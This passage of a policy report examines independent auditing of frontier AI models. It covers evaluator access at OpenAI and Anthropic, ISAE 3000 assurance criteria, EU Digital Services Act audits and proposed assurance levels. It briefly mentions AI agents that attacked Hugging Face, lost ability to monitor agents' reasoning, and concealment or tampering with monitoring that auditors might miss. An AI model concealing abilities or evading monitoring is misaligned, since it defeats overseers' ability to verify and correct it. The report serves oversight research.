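Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees matter because they tell an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

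Mother Jones is harsher, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of credible partners when nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI did face some outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it linking the programme to the AI safety accord it had signed at the White House in September.

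Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen assessors for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see its most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a critic. Enron had to complain to get Carl Bass off its account, whereas OpenAI can object before an assessor starts. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and it could do the same for rejected staff.

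Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit, because its researchers will help OpenAI find faults in training. That may well make the models safer, but a financial auditor who helped design a client's systems could not then give an opinion on them. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a press report that Mowshowitz relays.

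### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need insiders who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

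Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for her work and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

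OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told reporters that all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter left out. METR declined to comment.

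OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge these accounts. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but about six weeks later OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR. Any effect on other employees is harder to observe. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, an evaluator could get every document it asked for and still miss a problem that staff know about, because nobody would tell it which document to ask for.

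The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a company's officers from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor to make the company's accounts misleading. That rule covers only audits of accounts, so it doesn't protect evaluators of AI models. Apollo, one such evaluator, has negotiated a partial substitute with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

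### Who decides what the public reads

A company can't edit its auditor's opinion, but AI developers have a say in what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

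Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Anthropic gains from keeping those details secret, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

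Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence secret. Investors see the opinion but never the letters from the bank. They can accept this because PCAOB inspectors are entitled to read the file and judge whether it supports the opinion. Nobody has a similar right to read METR's evidence on Anthropic. An inspector could have tested METR's conclusions without giving Anthropic's competitors a roadmap. McCandlish's argument is therefore a good reason to redact a public report, but not to go without an inspector.

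Transluce faces a stricter limit at OpenAI. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. An unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the limit covers the kind of model that caused the most serious known incident. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but isn't a public inspector.

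Timing also affects what readers learn. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give a company time to close a hole before they describe it, so that criminals can't use it. But if a developer's staff ignored a warning last spring, the company can't fix that now, and a delay mainly spares it embarrassment. Even when there is something to fix, readers should learn that the developer's own checks missed it.

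According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without the developer's editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The remaining disagreement is largely about what a company may call confidential. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask the evaluator to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The columnist, a start-up investor, proposes that an independent security expert decide what to withhold, rather than the company, which has the most to lose. Every public report would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement.

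### An auditor of auditors

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made an early case for copying these institutions. They compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and argued that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account without rules on who may audit, what access auditors get and who oversees them. Their proposals included an oversight board modelled on the PCAOB.

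Brundage and colleagues have since described such a body in more detail. It would be a non-profit, so that it could compete for experts by paying more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit, it might have a separate team repeat the work with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body, and many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

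The PCAOB itself has had trouble with independence. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over a scheme to give KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of the PCAOB employees had moved to KPMG or hoped to. An AI inspectorate would recruit from an even smaller group of experts, most of whom could earn far more at AI developers. PCAOB inspectors can also check audits against written standards, while an AI inspectorate would have to judge audits before anyone had agreed what a good one contains.

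Until such a body exists, evaluators can at least disclose the conditions they work under. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report its conditions at OpenAI. Readers will see how OpenAI limited the work, but the limits will still apply. AEF-1 is also voluntary, and evaluators with more to hide are less likely to use it.

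Changing who pays may do more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with private auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

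The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Repeat measurements also work better for a chimney than for a claim about what a model can't do. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that auditors report differently when the company they examine doesn't choose or pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists cites the opposite case of bond sellers, who could shop for the credit rating they wanted before the 2008 crash. She wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, but Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly that autumn.

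No licence exists for AI auditors yet. California has passed a law to create a registry of them, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic level and specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills that AI assurance requires, as groundwork for possible professional certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has examined how AI assurance might become a profession.

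Requiring evaluators to be certified could keep out people who can't run a competent test, and the threat of losing certification could discourage dishonesty. But an exam written in 2026 might not test the skills an evaluator will need in 2028, and strict entry rules could exclude good researchers from a field that has few. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do technical work on an audit under someone who is accredited.

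Liability is harder to copy. The lender in *Ultramares* had at least read the accounts before it lost money. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients have no contract with the developer or its auditor and have probably never heard of the audit. A court would have to decide whether the auditor owed them anything, and whether a better test would have prevented the attack. Brundage and colleagues, however, worry that small evaluators will refuse to examine the riskiest models because one lawsuit could ruin them. They want legal protection for good-faith work that meets recognised standards, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The damage from a large attack could far exceed everything an evaluator owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it little reason to be more careful about the worst outcomes. The developer has more money and more control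 over the model, so it makes more sense to place most of the liability there.

### What "audited" would promise

After 180 years of company audits, the public still expects more of auditors than auditors agree to do. Brenda Porter, an accounting scholar, divided this expectation gap into three parts in 1993. First, people may expect something that no auditor could provide at a reasonable cost, such as a guarantee that no fraud has occurred. Second, auditing standards may require less than the public could reasonably ask. Third, auditors may fail to meet the standards, as inspectors often find.

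Porter's division assumes that someone has written the standards. If a company collapses after a clean audit, investigators can compare the auditor's file with the rules and say whether the auditor was careless, the rules were weak or investors expected too much. If a model helps someone carry out an attack after a clean AI audit, the evaluator can reply that the attack method was outside the audit's scope. Without written standards, nobody could show that it should have been included. The public would learn less from the failure and might conclude that AI audits are worthless.

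Michael Power makes a more radical criticism in *The Audit Society*, which describes how auditing spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from companies to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely observe the quality of teaching or care directly, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling it. Organisations learned to produce the paperwork, but this "ritual of verification" showed little about how good the teaching or care was. When an audit failed, people usually asked for more auditing.

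The response to the attack on Hugging Face fits part of this description. Within about two months, the leading developers, the White House and California had all endorsed outside evaluators, although the evaluators were still asking for standards, access and staff. METR's recent work fits less well, because Power's argument implies that reports will be soothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that they might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Publishing such a disagreement is more than a ritual. But METR had unusually deep access and didn't depend on Anthropic's fees, and an evaluator that needed Anthropic for both access and fees might have found it easier to agree.

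Readers may therefore expect more from an "audit" of AI than from one in finance. Readers of "audited accounts" can assume that a licensed firm applied published standards and that an inspector may open its files. Readers of "audited model" may assume the same, but none of it is true yet. They may also think the phrase means that the model is safe, whereas few investors think an audited company is bound to make a profit. OpenAI calls its November programme "assessments", which is more accurate. The White House accord, as CNBC quotes it, encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", without distinguishing between the two.

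## Assurance standards for subjects other than accounts

A financial audit is one type of assurance engagement. In these engagements, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion, for others to rely on, about how a subject measures up to criteria. Accountants also examine sustainability reports, internal controls and compliance with regulations, usually under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. Its definition of an assurance engagement doesn't require the subject to be financial accounts, so AI auditing might fit this standard better than the rules for auditing accounts.

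### Why Shea Brown calls the comparison "okay"

Shea Brown founded BABL AI, which audits AI systems under ISAE 3000. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that financial auditing is an "okay" analogy for AI. He accepts that AI systems are dynamic and complex in ways that balance sheets aren't. But he thinks the logic of an audit lies in how a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion relate to each other, which is the same whatever the claim is about. A software company that calls its hiring tool fair and a manufacturer that reports a profit of 12 million both want strangers to believe them, and in both cases an independent auditor can compare the evidence with agreed criteria and sign a conclusion.

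Brown worries that AI researchers and legislators will spend years reinventing this arrangement. In April 2026 Virginia told a legislative commission to study whether "independent verification organizations" could assess AI models and to report by 1 November. The commission has to consider what metrics exist, which standards apply and how to check compliance. Brown points out that ISAE 3000 already provides a structure for answering such questions.

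He also distinguishes testing, which shows what a system does, from assurance, in which a practitioner judges whether the test results support a claim.

His argument is mainly about a particular system in a particular setting, such as a hiring tool's decisions or a chatbot's compliance with a content policy. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so it is a harder test of the argument.

### Five roles

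Suppose a railway company claims that no more than 2% of its chatbot's answers to passengers about refunds in May misstated the refund policy. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines five roles in checking such a claim.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Is responsible for the subject | The railway |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures the subject against the criteria | A testing company that grades the answers |
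| Engaging party | Commissions the engagement | The rail regulator |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives an independent conclusion | An audit firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the report | The regulator and passenger groups |

One organisation can have several roles. For example, the railway could grade the answers itself and also hire the audit firm. But every engagement needs at least a responsible party, a practitioner and intended users.

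The IAASB calls an engagement an attestation engagement if someone else does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, and a direct engagement if the practitioner does both. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report resembled an attestation engagement, while its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were closer to a direct engagement.

In an attestation, whoever measures the subject must have a reasonable basis for the result before the practitioner examines it, and the practitioner's check can't substitute for that basis. A developer therefore couldn't announce that its model was safe and leave the auditor to find out whether it had grounds for the claim.

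### The railway's claim under five tests

Before accepting an engagement, the auditor has to decide whether the subject can be measured consistently, whether the evidence will be available and whether the criteria are suitable. Under the IAASB standard, suitable criteria have five characteristics.

- **Relevance:** the result helps the intended users make decisions. A regulator deciding whether the railway may close its telephone line needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong about refunds. The chatbot's average response time would be much less useful.
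- **Completeness:** the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. If only false statements counted as errors, the chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing to answer. The grading rules also have to cover an answer that is correct but omits the deadline for a claim.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Two graders could mark the same 200 answers independently. If they disagreed about 40 of them, the rules would need more work.
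- **Neutrality:** the criteria don't tilt the result. The railway can't leave out questions about cancelled trains because they are difficult.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can understand the result. A passenger group should be able to see that "2%" means 2% of answers about refunds, and not 2% of passengers.

The auditor can then collect the evidence. If the railway logged 40,000 answers about refunds in May, the auditor might check a random sample of 1,500 and find 18 errors, a rate of 1.2%. The auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.8%, which supports the claim. With 25 errors, the sample rate would still be under 2%, but the upper bound would be about 2.3%, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

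Brown's list of questions that the profession has yet to settle for AI includes how many outputs make a sufficient sample. For a closed month with a complete log, an auditor can answer this with ordinary statistics once someone has decided what error rate is tolerable.

Accountants would call the railway's grading rules specially developed criteria, because they were written for this engagement. Established criteria come from the law, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process. Auditors may presume that established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and nothing suggests otherwise. Specially developed criteria require more work from the auditor. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that these criteria suit their purposes, which the rail regulator could do before the grading starts. According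 to Brown, most criteria for AI are currently specially developed.

### Where a claim about weapons stalls

A frontier developer might want assurance on the claim "this general-purpose model does not give serious help with weapons". The word "serious" is a problem because the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

The developer could make the claim more precise: "In trials in June, 60 biology graduates who used the model scored on average no more than 10 points higher on a 100-point planning exercise than 60 who did not." An auditor could check that the researchers assigned the graduates at random, regrade some of the answers and recalculate the averages. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to report on that aspect, but the auditor may need to tell readers that the report doesn't cover the rest.

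But the developer wanted assurance on the original claim, and three problems prevent this. The criteria would be incomplete unless they covered every relevant weapon, type of user and method of attack, including methods not yet invented. They would be unreliable because the result depends on elicitation, so two competent teams could apply the same written criteria and reach different conclusions. And the auditor has to expect to obtain enough evidence to support a conclusion, but however many attempts fail, another method might still work.

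The IAASB doesn't permit limited assurance on a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance. In a limited engagement, the auditor would do less work and say only that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the model gave serious help with weapons. The subject would still have to be measurable. An auditor also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance halfway through because the evidence turned out to be insufficient.

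This also makes it harder to borrow the split conclusion that accountants give on financial forecasts under a separate standard. ISAE 3000 would first require a developer's assumption about future attackers to be something that can be measured against suitable criteria.

If the preconditions are missing and can't be met, the auditor must refuse the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A report on legally required work still can't claim to follow ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem later has to consider withdrawing. One who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

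The auditor could therefore report on the June trials but not on the general claim. Even the narrower report could mislead people. The IAASB suggests that an auditor asked about one part of a larger subject consider whether that part is likely to meet users' needs. Its example is a company that wants assurance on its successful environmental programmes but not on larger ones with worse results. A developer could similarly commission a report on its biology trials because its cyberattack results were worse.

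### Certifying the management or examining the system

A developer that can't get assurance on the weapons claim could seek certification of something easier to examine. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its use of AI. A company that meets the requirements can be certified, much as it can for information security.

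*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in *Compact*, a magazine published by KPMG in the Netherlands, points out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that certify companies, covers assurance on individual AI systems. It concludes that the two standards alone can't provide the assurance that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The railway could have a certificate, a risk register and a manager responsible for its chatbot, and the chatbot could still give wrong answers to one passenger in ten.

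An ISAE 3000 engagement doesn't necessarily test the AI itself. *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, describes how a practitioner could use the standard to examine a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The resulting report would be about management, so a customer who sees "ISAE 3000" on the cover has to read further to find out whether anyone tested the AI.

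ACCA and EY sort assessments into three types. Governance assessments examine a company's policies, processes and staff, conformity assessments check compliance with laws or standards, and performance assessments measure qualities such as accuracy. ACCA and EY note that the types overlap. For instance, an examination against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that few of the available resources cover both the process of building an AI system and the outcomes it produces, and that few offer evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

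Compact proposes that auditors examine both a company's procedures and its AI system. It uses the example of a fictional lender, SmartLoan, whose AI system scores loan applicants. For each of three criteria, the example pairs a review of SmartLoan's procedures with a check on the system itself.

| Criterion | Procedures | System |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the company have a policy on bias, and did it follow it? | Compare approval rates for different groups |
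| Reliability | Does it keep records of error rates and changes in performance? | Rerun old applications and compare the scores |
| Security | Does it control access to the model and to applicants' data? | Inspect 5 to 10 data-handling operations for proper encryption |

The example supports KPMG's argument that auditors needn't wait for a dedicated standard. SmartLoan's system has one purpose, and its score leads to approval, rejection or review by a person. An auditor can enter the same income and debts again and expect the same score. A general-purpose chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so its auditor has to decide which differences matter.

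The article's fairness test is incomplete because it doesn't specify a tolerable gap in approval rates. If SmartLoan approves 60% of men and 54% of women, the test doesn't establish whether the 6-percentage-point gap is acceptable. The article advises auditors to tailor the criteria to each system. To keep audits consistent, it recommends defining those criteria clearly and adopting recognised frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, although it says these two standards don't cover assurance on individual systems.

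The security sample is also small. If ten randomly chosen operations were all encrypted, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 26%. That may be enough if one program encrypts everything the same way and nobody has changed it, but not if employees handle each file by hand.

Compact also suggests that reports distinguish procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as direct tests, from those that support only limited assurance, such as reviews of controls. This doesn't fit the IAASB's ISAE 3000 well. Under that standard, the level of assurance applies to the conclusion as a whole, and an auditor who relies on a company's controls for reasonable assurance has to test whether they work.

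### What accountants' institutes have produced

The American and Canadian accountants' institutes published their views in a series of three papers. The series page, AICPA & CIMA's *CPA Canada & AICPA Series on AI* (2025), lists the paper on assurance as the second part of "Closing the AI trust gap". According to Accounting Today, that paper counts systems that keep adapting and the lack of suitable criteria among the main obstacles to assurance. The institutes expect some assurance teams to need data scientists or AI engineers.

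Their interim solution is to let the company responsible for the system, or whoever commissions the engagement, select the criteria. The commissioning party then decides whether they suit its purposes. This works for the railway because the regulator commissions the engagement and can reject weak criteria. But a developer that commissions assurance on its own model would both select and approve the criteria. The IAASB requires the auditor to judge their suitability as well, and considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose them.

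In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes software for auditors, calls choosing the criteria "scope negotiation". The vendor first considers its own risks and what it is trying to prevent, which help determine the criteria. If the United States doesn't set its own standards soon, she expects many narrow criteria to develop for particular industries and technologies. EY's Richard Jackson adds that tolerances should depend on use, since people can accept less precision from an AI system that books holidays than from one that performs heart surgery.

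Narrow criteria of this kind would suit the railway better than the frontier developer. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, however, expects engagements at developers to concentrate on how a system functions, and engagements at companies that use the system to concentrate more on governance. If she is right, auditors will examine behaviour mostly where a model's uses are open-ended, and less where a fixed use makes behaviour easier to measure. She may expect this because developers know more about their models, but a company with a single use for a model can better say what a wrong answer would be.

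German accountants already have a standard for voluntary audits of AI systems, IDW PS 861. The Institute of Public Auditors in Germany issued the current version in March 2023. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), a summary by a firm that offers such audits, the resulting reports are based on ISAE 3000. The criteria cover ethics, law, traceability, IT security and performance.

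The auditor examines the company's description of its AI system and management's statement on how it meets the selected criteria. ACCA and EY note that the company can choose an "adequacy audit" or an "effectiveness audit", both with reasonable assurance. In German auditing practice, an adequacy audit covers whether suitable measures are in place, and an effectiveness audit also covers whether they worked over a period. For the railway, an adequacy audit could confirm that it had appointed someone to review doubtful answers about refunds. An effectiveness audit would also check whether that person had reviewed them from January to June.

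The German approach gives the auditor written claims to test, which many AI evaluators lack. But the company writes the description, so its lawyers could keep the claims modest. The five subjects also need measurable content. An auditor can't give an opinion on "performance" until someone adds a figure like the railway's 2%.

ACCA and EY write that vague criteria may make it difficult to provide assurance at all. They cite British guidance that distinguishes six kinds of explanation for an AI decision. An auditor who had to confirm that a system was "explainable" would first need to know which kind the reader wanted.

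### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and these audits include algorithms. The auditor checks whether the companies comply with the Act, including their duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion.

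According to Brown, the European Commission explicitly used ISAE 3000 as the benchmark for its audit rules. The Commission required reasonable assurance and referred to ISQM 1, the international standard for managing quality at audit firms. BABL AI had campaigned for this approach. The four largest accounting firms took part in early audits.

Brown reports that most of the requirements concerned procedures. Auditors had to find out, for example, whether a platform had a process for managing risks, documented its systems adequately and followed its own policies. Accounting firms have plenty of experience with such questions. If the Act requires a yearly risk assessment, the auditor can ask for the document, check its date and see whether it covers the required subjects.

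The behaviour of algorithms was much harder to audit. The Act requires a platform's measures against systemic risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Suppose a video platform changes its recommendation algorithm to show teenagers fewer videos about extreme dieting, and the share of such videos in their feeds falls from 3.0% to 2.4%. The auditor needs a definition of "extreme dieting", a fair sample of feeds and an estimate of what teenagers would have seen without the change. Even then, one audit firm might call any clear reduction effective, while another might require the share to fall by half.

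Brown says that criteria for judging algorithms' behaviour were largely absent, so firms built them from the law and added their own tests of what was sufficient. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that criteria laid down in law are suitable, but a word like "effective" without a measure comes close to the vague expectations that the IAASB excludes. If each firm chooses its own measure, differences between the opinions on two platforms may reflect differences between the audit firms rather than the platforms.

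Some duties concerning algorithms are more definite. The Act requires the platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. An auditor can create two accounts with different viewing histories, select that version on both and see whether the histories still affect the recommendations. Auditors can test a duty like this because its result is observable. A duty to have an "adequate" procedure, however, may be as vague as a duty to be effective.

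Brown treats these audits as proof that ISAE 3000 works for algorithms. His evidence is that the framework was usable, the engagements had a coherent structure and practitioners understood the reporting requirements. This suggests that firms could carry out the audits, but it doesn't show that users could rely on the opinions or that the platforms became safer. He gives no count of positive and negative opinions and quotes none of the audit reports.

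ACCA and EY partly support Brown, since they use the Act as an example of assessments that cover governance and control processes around an AI system. But EY also sells assurance, so its support is not disinterested. Brown's criticism of the technical side doesn't go against his interests either, because BABL sells technical audits.

### A sound framework with empty criteria

A report under ISAE 3000 could look impressive and mean very little. Suppose a developer asks for assurance on the claim that it "considers catastrophic risks before each release". The auditor reads the minutes, interviews the managers, confirms that they discussed those risks at every meeting, and signs a report offering reasonable assurance. A hospital administrator might find it as convincing as an audit of the developer's accounts, although the managers could have considered the risks and released a dangerous model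 anyway. The DNA laboratories met their validation standard just as easily.

Brown would blame the criteria rather than the framework. He writes of the Digital Services Act audits that "the container was ready; the contents were not." He therefore thinks people should focus on writing criteria for fairness, safety, robustness and accuracy, and leave the rules on independence, evidence and reporting as they are.

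ISAE 3000 gives him some support, because an auditor who followed it shouldn't accept the developer's claim as evidence of safety. Criteria that omit whether the managers acted on the risks are incomplete for a hospital deciding whether to use the model. Specially developed criteria are also unsuitable if the resulting report misleads its intended users. The IAASB tells auditors to consider whether a client wants to associate the auditor's name with a subject inappropriately. A misleading report would usually mean that the auditor had misapplied the standard.

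However, auditors often lose a fee if they decide that the criteria are unsuitable and refuse the engagement. Another firm may then accept the developer's claim after adding a sentence about the limits of the work. The rule that auditors should refuse such engagements protects the public only if someone checks how they apply it, and no inspector does this for AI assurance yet.

Brown also lists gaps other than criteria. He wants guidance on applying ideas such as sufficient evidence and material misstatement to systems whose outputs vary between runs. He also wants practitioners with both assurance skills and technical knowledge, since the firms best placed to do technical work often lack deep assurance training, and firms with that training often lack the technical knowledge.

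ISAE 3000 makes this shortage of skills hard to avoid. The partner in charge needs extensive assurance training and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The partner can use outside experts but has to evaluate their work. An accountant who relied on a laboratory's weapons tests, for instance, would need to recognise when the laboratory had given the model too little computing power. Technical evaluators can use the standard without being accountants, but they must follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

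Brown is optimistic partly because accountants have extended their methods before, to environmental auditing, cybersecurity and sustainability reports. For sustainability, the IAASB first published *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) and later added a dedicated international standard. This precedent suggests that a general framework can be a useful start. It is more encouraging for the railway than for the weapons claim, because someone can measure or estimate a company's fuel use and emissions, even if poorly, but nobody has a comparable unit for all the harm a model could help someone do.

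Accounting firms would also benefit if lawmakers accepted Brown's argument, since their staff already know the standard. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a press release for the two institutes' report, promotes assurance led by accountants and names PwC as a firm already embracing it. Accounting Today reports that CPA Canada has since asked the Canadian government to advance a framework for independent AI assurance. BABL sells both AI audits and training for AI auditors. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the same organisations admit that criteria are missing. But their interests are a reason to ask for independent evidence that the framework produces reliable reports on AI.

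An experiment could give two firms the same written criteria, system and budget, and have them work without contact. If they agreed about the railway's chatbot, that would support Brown's view that good criteria were the missing part. If they then disagreed about the weapons claim because one team was better at getting help from the model, clearer criteria alone would not be enough.

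## Designs that mix auditing with other oversight

Clear criteria are of little use to evaluators who lack the skill or access to apply them, so several proposals combine an audit with methods from outside accounting. Some borrow inspections from arms control, others resident examiners from banking or structured safety arguments from engineering. Illinois and California wrote parts of these designs into law in 2026, though often in a weaker form than the designers wanted.

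### Four levels of assurance

Accountants usually offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for examinations of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access, takes longer and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets and does | What the auditor can still miss | Expected to be ready |
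|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries several versions of a model, with filters on and off; runs private tests; interviews key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sees samples of training logs and records of decisions; repeats some of the company's own tests; interviews staff in several departments | Secret training runs; problems in areas nobody sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
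| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to every model, to computing records and to internal messages about safety; may examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks the hardware; makes unannounced inspections; several independent teams take part | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

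The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. For now, they recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Level 4 comes from arms control, where inspectors have to assume the other side will cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need Level 4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

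They also give a sample conclusion for each level. At level 1, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing through the API found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own tests gave the results it reported and that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, computing records might show that the company had carried out no secret training above an agreed size. At level 4, hardware checks that would work even if the company tried to cheat might confirm that it had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities.

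Only the level 1 conclusion is about what a model can do, while the other three are about what the company did, which auditors can establish more firmly. Auditors at the higher levels would also study the models in more depth, including their internal calculations, but someone could still invent a better way to elicit a dangerous ability. Level 4 auditors could therefore be far more certain about a company's training runs than about its models' abilities.

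The main danger of a numbered scale is that customers may read "level 3" as a safety rating. The number describes the auditor's confidence, and a level 3 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards were very poor. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call level 1 work an audit. They respond by spelling out what each level can't detect, which helps readers who look beyond the number.

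### Licensed verification organisations

A government could instead decide what AI systems must achieve and let private organisations check whether they do. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a system in 2023, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar one. In such systems, according to *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece by policy analyst Keller Scholl, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses "independent verification organisations". A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return it is partly protected from lawsuits.

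Suppose the government limits how often a model may help untrained people break into hospital networks. Each licensed organisation would devise its own tests, negotiate the access it needs, and then issue or refuse a certificate. If models certified by one organisation kept exceeding the limit, the government could withdraw that organisation's licence.

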